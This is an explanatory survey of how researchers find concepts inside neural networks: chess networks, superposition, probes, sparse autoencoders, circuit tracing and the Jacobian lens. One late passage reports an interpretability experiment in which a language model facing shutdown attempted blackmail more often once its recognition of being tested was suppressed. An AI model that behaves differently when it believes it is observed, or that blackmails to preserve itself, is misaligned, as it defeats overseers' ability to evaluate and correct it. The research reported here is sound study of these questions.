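# Interpreting the concepts that neural networks form on their own

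## Concepts that arise in training

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program performs a task well. Engineers choose the task, the data and the general layout of the network, but they do not write the method it uses to solve the task. When researchers examine the intermediate calculations of a trained network, they often find parts that respond to something recognisable, such as a curved edge in a photograph or a king in check. A *learned concept* is a pattern inside a trained network that stands for something and is useful for the network's task, but that no one designed.

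Interpretability is the field that studies the insides of neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown rather than built, and note that this makes the field odd. Researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with an animal, but they still do not know how the network does most of what it does.

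### Layers, activations and training

A network calculates in stages called layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a set of grids that mark where each kind of chess piece stands. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the network's parameters (the weights), adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This gives a new list, which passes to the next layer. Each entry in the list belongs to one *neuron*, and the whole list is the layer's *activation* for that input. Changing the photograph changes the activations but not the weights. The last layer's list is the network's output, such as a score for each of a thousand possible labels.

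Training starts with random weights, so the network's outputs are useless at first. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples. Gradient descent uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, then moves each weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss usually scores only a network's final output, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score even if their middle layers work differently. Suppose one network tells dogs from cats by the shape of the ears and another by the texture of the fur. If the two cues agree in every training photograph, the score doesn't distinguish the networks. Training therefore fixes what a network must achieve but only partly determines which concepts it uses. The data, the layout of the layers and gradient descent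 all favour some solutions over others, but nobody chooses the concepts one by one.

### Two ways of building a chess program

Chess shows the difference because people once chose the concepts for chess programs one by one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. In *Deep Blue*, its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how it judged a position. It recognised about 8,000 patterns, gave each a value, and essentially added the values up. One table dealt with rooks on files, the columns of the board. For each file, the chip checked whether an enemy pawn stood there, what blocked the way, whether the player's own pawn was on the file, how many rooks had a clear view along it, and how near it was to the centre, then used the results to look up a value. The team created or tuned the large majority of features and weights by hand. They added new features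 after the machine misjudged positions in its 1996 match against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, had no such table. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list everything about chess that they supplied. The program had the rules, inputs and outputs in the shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which set how much randomness went into its exploration), and a cap on the length of games. It saw no human games. Its network takes a position and gives two outputs: **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, a forecast of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead, and from that search comes a better-informed set of move probabilities,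 **π**. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way until it ends with some result *z*. Training then reduces the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third penalises large parameters, where θ stands for all the parameters and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has no term for rooks, open files, king safety or the activations of any middle layer.

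After nine hours of training and 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which scored positions by a weighted sum of handcrafted features, much as Deep Blue had. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. The same training method also produced strong players of Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so most of AlphaZero's chess knowledge must lie in its trained weights rather than in the training method.

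In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could reconstruct many human chess concepts, at least in part, from the network's activations, and that most of these could not be reconstructed before training. The result means more than it would for an image classifier, which gets human categories from the labels people wrote, because AlphaZero learned only from the rules and its own games.

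The overlap with human concepts has limits. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could read ideas such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. The deeper layers may hold concepts that chess players have no name for. Alternatively, they may be used to choose a move rather than to describe the position. McGrath and colleagues leave both readings open for the later layers of AlphaZero.

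### The "Zoom In" programme

Researchers had looked at individual neurons for years before *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020), an essay in the online journal *Distill*, set out a research programme. It proposed that single neurons and even single weights deserve serious investigation, and took most of its examples from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The essay compared this work with early microscopy, noting that microscopes languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke's drawings, which included the first picture of a cell, turned them into scientific instruments.

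"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" made three claims, modeled on the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative and thought a strong version was worth stating even if it might prove false.

According to the essay, **features** are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to **directions**. A feature here is a single number that the network computes from each input and that is a candidate for a meaningful unit. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at one orientation, and the feature is "a curve at this angle". A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In a layer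 with two neurons, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an input produces the activation (1, 2), the value along that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Drawn on paper, the activation is a point, the direction is an arrow, and 2.2 is how far the point lies along the arrow. A single neuron corresponds to the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1).

Many researchers doubted that such neurons detected what they seemed to detect. A neuron that seems to detect dogs, for example, might instead detect a texture that usually appears with dogs. For the curve neurons, the essay offered seven lines of evidence. Images that a computer generated to excite the neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. Artificial curves also excited them. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next angle started. The weights leading into the neurons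 could be read as a method for finding curves, and later neurons used the curve neurons' output to detect circles and spirals. A version with every weight set by hand behaved much like the original. This evidence goes well beyond resemblance, though the researchers conceded that some other, rare stimulus might also excite the neurons.

**Circuits** are groups of features together with the weights that connect them. One car detector in InceptionV1 uses earlier features to detect windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues valued circuits because claims about them are falsifiable. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

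**Universality** is the claim that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports that a couple of simple visual features recurred in several image networks, and calls this evidence "anecdotal".

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The essay also reported the main obstacle to its programme, *polysemantic neurons*, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. These seem to share no hidden likeness, since images generated to excite the neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and pieces of programming code. Such neurons make circuits hard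 to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than a layer has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is active at strength 1, the value along its own direction is 1 and the value along each of the other two is −0.5. The network then replaces negative values with zero, which recovers the feature perfectly. If two features are active together, they interfere with each other and both come back at half strength. The scheme therefore works as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

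Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn through training to store more features than they have dimensions. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions in which to store them. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them, with some interference between them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition that there be far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of them. Large layers gain the most, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes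 that a feature stored this way is useful only to the extent that its value can still be recovered despite the interference.

Olah and colleagues had already seen what looked like superposition in a working network. InceptionV1 has a car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network seldom needs to recognise a car and a dog at the same spot in a picture, so later layers can usually distinguish the two.

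If this account is right, a list of neurons is a poor guide to a network's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could look for them. But researchers who posit features this way risk positing some that do not exist.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers differ on which features count as concepts. McGrath and colleagues count any function that a person defines in advance and that turns a chess position into a number, for example 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. This definition suits a search for human ideas in a network, but such a search cannot find an idea that nobody has had, because someone must write the function first.

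In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find chess concepts that were new to grandmasters, so they needed a definition that does not start from a list of human concepts. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who grasps the concept of a beak can use it to pick out the beaks of birds. They look for a direction in the network's activations with as few non-zero entries as possible, and test whether it can help another agent solve a problem. They acknowledge that this search may miss concepts that a network stores in a more complicated form.

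The everyday sense of "concept" requires more than this working definition. A person who has the concept of a beak can talk about beaks, wonder whether a platypus has one, and notice that they were wrong to call something a beak. A direction that helps a program find beaks need not support any of these abilities. In other ways the everyday sense requires less. Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, is a concept although it no longer helps anyone with chemistry, and "game" is a concept although nobody has reduced it to a minimal core. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects that many thinkers can share. The working definition is closest to the first view, but it doesn't require a thinker who understands the concepts.

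Knowing that a pattern of activations is useful also doesn't tell us what it represents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a pattern represents something only if it corresponds in the right way to features of the input, and through them to the outside world. A concept in a network therefore involves both the network's calculations and whatever the data describe.

Another family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds where a small patch of the image has fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected to find them. The network seems to use these neurons to find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background. Researchers could test this by studying the network, but they would need to study photographs to test whether a change in the level of detail often marks an object's edge. Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues that brains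 might contain similar detectors, which only research on brains could confirm.

In *model-directed* interpretation, researchers study a network's internals to learn how it works, including which concepts it actually uses and how. In *world-directed* interpretation, they study the internals to learn about the subject of the training data, so they need to determine when a concept that is useful to the network also gives people true information about the things it stands for.

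## Methods for finding a network's concepts

To learn about a network or the subject it was trained on, researchers must first find its concepts among the thousands of numbers in its layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods by where they start. Concept-based methods start with an idea people already have, such as a pinned piece in chess, and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Reverse engineering starts with the network and breaks its activations into parts. It can find an idea that nobody thought to look for, but the parts are unlabelled, so researchers must then work out what each one does.

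### Probes and concept vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a named property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network represents the bishop pair, which a player has while both of their bishops are on the board. She collects several thousand positions and labels each one 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. She then runs the positions through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation *h* of one layer each time. A linear probe computes

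*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *c*)

Here *w* holds one weight for each neuron, *w* · *h* is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations, *c* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts *w* and *c* to bring *p* close to 1 for positions with the label 1 and close to 0 for the others. Finally, the researcher measures how often the probe is right on positions outside its training data.

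The probe gives an accuracy and a direction, *w*. High accuracy means that the layer carries information about the bishop pair that a weighted sum of its activations can pick out. The direction *w* can serve as a *concept vector*, which represents the concept in activation space. A quicker way to get such a vector is to take the average activations over inputs that involve the concept and subtract the average over inputs that do not. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, notes that researchers commonly penalize the size of the weights in *w*. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe relies on only a few neurons.

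The main difficulty with probes is getting labels. A computer can check for two bishops, but nobody has a reliable rule for "White has the initiative". Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can find only concepts that people have defined precisely enough to produce good data. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for language models from Burns and colleagues, takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a direction that gives them consistent probabilities, so that if one gets 0.9 the other gets about 0.1. Someone still has to write the pairs, but nobody has to label which statement is true. Schut and colleagues also compare contrasting sets of activations to search for new chess concepts, without anyone naming the concept beforehand.

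The probe also has to be simple. A chess position shows whether a player has both bishops, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could detect the bishop pair from the raw input alone. A powerful probe's high accuracy may therefore reflect its own calculations rather than the network's. A linear probe can calculate little on its own, so researchers credit its success to the network, but it will miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

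Even an accurate linear probe shows only a correlation between a network's activations and a concept. If a network tells dogs from cats by their fur alone, a probe for ear shape may still succeed, because ear shape and fur are correlated in the photographs. A layer with thousands of neurons also contains many accidental patterns that a probe can fit. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend testing probes on data unlike their training data, and treating a successful probe as a hypothesis about what the network uses. Testing that hypothesis requires an intervention, such as changing the activation along *w* and checking whether the output changes as expected.

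### Sparse autoencoders

Methods that start from the network need a way to divide an activation into parts. Individual neurons work poorly as parts because many are polysemantic. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, finds the directions along which activations vary most, but it cannot return more directions than the layer has neurons, so it cannot find every feature in a layer with superposition.

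A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return more. It is a small second network that researchers train on a large collection of recorded activations, with no labels. In the simplest version, an encoder turns each activation *h* into a list of feature strengths:

*f* = ReLU(*W h* + *b*)

*W* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of constants called the bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* has more entries than *h*, often many times more. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as *D f*. The table *D* is the dictionary, and each of its columns is a direction that belongs to one candidate feature. The rebuilt activation is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength in *f*. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to reduce the average of

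‖*h* − *D f*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The squared error measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The penalty ‖*f*‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. Researchers would ideally penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. The sum changes continuously, and penalising it also tends to leave few features active. The columns of *D* usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

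The earlier example of superposition, a two-neuron layer that holds three features at 120 degrees to one another, shows how this works. The features' directions, each of length 1, are

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose an SAE has these three directions as the columns of *D* and the rows of *W*, and that its bias is zero. If only the second feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is 2*d*₂ = (−1, 1.73). Its dot product is 2 with *d*₂ and −1 with each of the other directions. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so *f* = (0, 2, 0). The decoder then returns 2*d*₂, the original activation.

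If the first two features are both active at strength 1, they interfere. The activation is *d*₁ + *d*₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which the SAE encodes as *f* = (0.5, 0.5, 0), so it rebuilds only half the activation. A different *W* could encode this pair correctly, along with each feature on its own, but it would then get another pair wrong, because the three directions add up to zero. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the SAE detects none of them.

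The method therefore needs features to be rare. If each of the three is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, an active feature overlaps with at least one other 75% of the time. If each is active on 1% of inputs, this happens about 2% of the time, and almost every reading is exact. Directions in a large layer can be much closer to perpendicular than these three, which makes the error from each overlap smaller, but the errors still add up if many features are active together.

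The example also shows why the penalty helps training find the right directions. A dictionary with the positive and negative directions along each axis could rebuild every activation perfectly. But to rebuild (−1, 1.73), it would need one feature at strength 1 and another at 1.73, for a total strength of 2.73. The dictionary containing *d*₂ needs a total of only 2. However, the penalty also pushes readings slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, the training loss is lowest when a lone feature of strength 2 is read as 1.9. Some newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries in *f*.

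SAEs are based on the assumptions that a network stores concepts as directions, combines them by adding, and has only a few active at once. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the first assumption holds for many concepts but not all. They also report that an SAE can leave out information the model needs. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

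The features an SAE finds also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had one. In one case, a single SAE feature identified grammatical sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels. Sharkey and colleagues write that, more often, no small set of features matches the concept a researcher needs. The dictionary might be too small, or the network might divide the subject differently than people do. Researchers also dispute whether the features belong to the network or only to the SAE.

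Researchers can direct an SAE's search for concepts by changing its training loss. Poupart wanted to find the concepts behind a chess network's plans, so he trained an SAE on pairs of activations from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Both members of a pair included the same starting position, but one also included a later position from a good line of play, and the other a later position from a worse line. He split the SAE's features into two groups and added terms to the loss that encouraged the first group to have the same activations for both lines and discouraged features in the second from being active for both. The second group should therefore capture what distinguishes the plans, but the separation was imperfect, and both groups included features too specific to be useful.

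### How features get their names

An SAE returns features as numbered columns, without names. To name a feature, researchers usually run the network on many inputs, collect those that activate the feature most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Poupart shows a chess position from the 16 samples that most activated one feature. In that position, the feature is active on the king, on a traditional safe square for the king, and on the path between them. He suggests that the feature concerns protection. He chose such examples by hand, so we can't tell from them how many features are this clear.

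Sharkey and colleagues list several ways this method can mislead. For example, people tend to see ideas they already know. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the top examples for directions in BERT, a language model from 2018, and the annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Other researchers found that directions chosen at random often seem meaningful too. A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that a direction is one of the network's real parts.

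Naming millions of features by hand would take too long, so researchers now give much of this work to language models. Usually, a language model reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. A language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new examples. The closer the predictions are to the feature's real activity, the higher the label's score. This improves on looking at examples because it tests the label on inputs that weren't used to write it. But a low score is hard to interpret, since the feature may have no clear meaning or the language model may have described it badly.

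Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, separated these possibilities. Boltz-1 is an open-source network that predicts the structures of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. An SAE had rewritten lists of 384 numbers from one of its middle layers as combinations of 2,048 features. To test whether a feature had a consistent meaning, Jedryszek and Crook showed Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, four stretches of protein where the feature was active and one where it was not. Claude had to pick the odd one out, which it could do without a label for the feature. Random guesses would be right a fifth of the time, and a feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time. Of 141 features, 17 passed.

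The test was sensitive to the limit on the length of Claude's answers. On 20 control features that each marked a single amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 0.17 with a limit of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.97 with a limit of 512. Without the controls, Jedryszek and Crook might have concluded that the features had no meaning.

In a separate step, Claude wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and the researchers tested predictions from these descriptions against a protein database. For example, if a feature marks amino acids that hold a zinc atom, it should be active unusually often at known zinc-binding sites. Only a few kinds of amino acid commonly hold zinc, and histidine is one of them, so a feature that marked every histidine would seem to detect zinc if the test included all amino acids. The researchers therefore compared histidines at zinc sites with other histidines.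 All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid, which Claude had seen highlighted. Of the 16 that also made a testable claim about the amino acid's surroundings, 11 passed. The other five had sounded equally plausible, and some may have failed only because there was too little data to confirm a true claim.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested what Claude's judgements depended on. A short rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted found the odd one out 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for Claude. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The test therefore mostly measured whether a feature preferred a particular amino acid, not whether it recognised a site with a biological function. Jedryszek and Crook suggest using odd ones out with the same amino acid, so that the judge must look at the surroundings.

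### From features to circuits

A label based on top examples describes what activates a feature, but not how the rest of the network uses it. Researchers study that use by changing activations, most directly with *activation patching*, in which they copy an activation from one run of the network into another.

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate activation patching on a network that classifies sounds. The network correctly identified one recording as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. They then ran the rain recording again, but replaced the output of one early component with its output from the vacuum-cleaner run. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Replacing the output of the corresponding component in either of the next two blocks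 of layers also changed the answer, but doing so in later blocks did not. These early components therefore carry information that can decide the answer.

Activation patching requires a separate run for every component, which is slow when there are millions of features. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one use of the calculus that drives training. The estimated change in a score *M* is

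Δ*M* = (∂*M*/∂*a*) · (*a*′ − *a*)

where *a* is a component's activation in one run and *a*′ its activation in the other. The derivative ∂*M*/∂*a* gives how fast the score changes as each entry of *a* changes. The estimate treats the network as a straight line between the two activations, so it can be wrong when the real effect curves.

*Circuit tracing* uses the same kind of calculation to link features into a computation. Modern language models are *transformers*, which alternate between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks called MLPs, which process the information at each word. The MLPs are hard to interpret because their neurons are polysemantic, so researchers replace them with *transcoders*. These have the same form as SAEs but learn to approximate an MLP's output from its input, using a sparse list of features.

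For a single input, researchers can then hold the attention pattern fixed and calculate how much each feature adds to later ones. If feature A is active at strength 2, and each unit of it raises the input to feature B by 0.5, then A contributes 1 to B. Researchers calculate this for every pair to build a large graph, then remove the weak links. The remaining paths run from the words of the input, through labelled features, to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which features for Jordan and for sport combine into one for a discussion of basketball.

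A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original network, because the transcoders only approximate it. Researchers can add *error nodes* to account for whatever the features fail to reproduce, but nobody knows what these nodes represent, and an important step may be hidden in them. To test a circuit, researchers turn off one of its features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Sharkey and colleagues say a circuit should also behave like the whole network on the task, contain no unnecessary parts, and leave out nothing important. They report that circuits have often fallen short of these standards. Some matched a network's average performance on a task but matched its behaviour on individual inputs poorly. Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that are easy to analyse, which makes the method look more general than it is.

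### Concepts that a language model can put into words

A traced circuit explains one output. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is instead used to find the representations that could lead a language model to produce a particular word, now or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the method, which needs neither labelled examples nor a second network to train.

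A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its text, and every layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, a table *U* turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token. An older method, the *logit lens*, applies *U* directly to a list from a middle layer to see which tokens score highest. This works fairly well near the end of the network, but earlier layers represent information differently, so the results there are often meaningless.

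The J-lens corrects for this difference. Let *h* be the list at some middle layer and *z* the list at the last layer, either for the same token or for a later one. The researchers calculate how a small change in each entry of *h* would change each entry of *z*. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian, and they average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*z*/∂*h*

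Multiplying *h* by *J* and then by *U* gives a score for every word, apart from a rescaling step. Averaging matters because a concept's effect in any one text depends on what that text requires, while the average keeps the concept's general tendency to produce a word. Each row of *UJ* is a direction in the middle layer that corresponds to one token, and that token names the concept.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the text nor the answer. They then measured how far the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

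Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step like this one, swapping the middle step changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% at the median. This suggests that the model used the idea of a spider before it worked out the number. If the swap had worked only because the "spider" direction contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

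When the researchers exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, such exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The method worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak in the lens, so the model may have represented those concepts in another way.

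Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can account for its *J-space* component. Typically about 25 directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether this part matters more than the rest, the researchers built concept vectors for unspoken intermediate steps by averaging activations rather than using the lens, then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, even though they accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation in the vectors. Swapping the remainders did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from entering the J-space later in the network. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the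 vectors did not come from the lens and the test could have shown that the remainders mattered more.

Much of what a language model does doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens. The model then answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of about equal length. It broke its own lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to state a line's length or work something out from it.

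After researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across a band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The strongest version of the removal reduced its score on questions with an unspoken middle step to almost zero. Its score on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

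The lens can also show that a model has recognised something its answers do not mention. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where, acting as an office assistant, it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the scenario. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model's recognition of the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most of the altered runs.

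The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which explains conscious access as the brain broadcasting a small amount of information to many separate processes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in language models, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences. The evidence that these directions help carry unspoken steps of reasoning doesn't depend on the comparison with brains.

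Other researchers have tested parts of the work on open models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's J-lens direction halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. This confirms that the directions affect which words a model produces, but not that models reason with them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why an averaged Jacobian comes close to the best possible linear reading of a layer, and how the non-linear parts of a network make it fall short.

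The J-lens may have a modest advantage over the simpler logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on Minerva-7B, using prompts where a word was present inside the model but suppressed in its output. In the middle layers, the logit lens detected 21 such prompts, and the J-lens detected the same 21 plus four more. In the early layers, each method detected several that the other missed, but these differences look like noise.

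The J-lens can identify only concepts that a single token can name. A concept such as "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in a text to mislead a language model) appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The lens also returns an unordered list, so if "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, the list does not show how the model relates them. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes two later variants that address some of these gaps. Concept Lens uses the context to recover full names, and R-Lens replaces the ordinary derivatives with another measure of influence to improve readings in early layers, where the original lens does worst. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the original lens returned almost nothing intelligible, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model has no such concepts there or the lens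 fails to detect them.

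## Telling a network's own concepts from products of the method

A positive result from any of these methods, like a blank result from the J-lens, may be produced by the method itself. A claim to have found concept C in a network is usually based on more limited evidence, such as a probe that predicts C accurately or an SAE feature whose strongest examples all involve C. These results can occur even if the network doesn't have the concept. The probe may have fitted an accidental pattern, the SAE may have divided the activations in one of many equally good ways, or the network may carry the information without using it.

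Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding standard for explanations of how a network works internally. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, a network might add the whole numbers from 1 to n. When n is 4, one explanation is that it keeps a running total of 1, 3, 6 and 10, and another is that it multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, then halves the result. Both explanations give the right answer for every n, so only the intermediate values can show which one describes the network.

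### From a reading to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes what is needed to get from a reading of a network to a claim about the network's own concepts. It compares cases from neuroscience, where researchers have faced similar problems for decades, with cases from artificial networks where a tempting inference failed. The paper contains no new experiments.

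Every result depends partly on the measurement. Activation patching can give different answers depending on how the researcher alters the input and which score she tracks. Suppose a patch raises the network's scores for the right answer and the main wrong answer by 2 each. A researcher who tracks the right answer's score will report a large effect, while one who tracks the gap between the two scores will report none. Hu and colleagues also cite studies of computer-generated images designed to excite a neuron. These images can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network calculates. They were one of the seven lines of evidence for the curve neurons in InceptionV1, so the other six provide more reliable support.

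The choice of unit, such as a single neuron or a whole layer, is also a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded every neuron that individually responded to certain details of an animal's task, and could still read those details from the combined activity of the remaining neurons. A search for selective neurons would have missed most of this information. In artificial networks, how selectively a neuron responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. But other researchers have found single neurons that have a clear meaning and change the output when manipulated, so neither level is right by default. Hu and colleagues recommend checking the neighbouring level. If a neuron seems to represent a concept, a researcher can test whether the rest of the layer carries the concept without it.

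A network may also carry information that it never uses. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one for the texture of an animal's fur and one for the shape of its ears, and the next layer might give the fur neuron a weight of 1 and the ear neuron a weight of 0. A probe could read ear shape from this layer perfectly, yet changing the ear neuron's value would not change the output. Real networks contain such unused information because training rewards correct outputs and does little to remove information that does no harm. Hu and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that language models encode linguistic properties even when the training task does not require them. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property doesn't necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour. In people, too, scientists can tell what category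 of object someone is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how the person will categorise it.

An intervention can show that a component matters but not what it does, and even the size of the effect can be misleading. Rushing and Nanda found that when researchers disable some of a transformer's attention units, called heads, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and a later component adds nothing while that head is working but adds 2 when it is missing. Removing the head lowers the score by only 1, a third of its real contribution.

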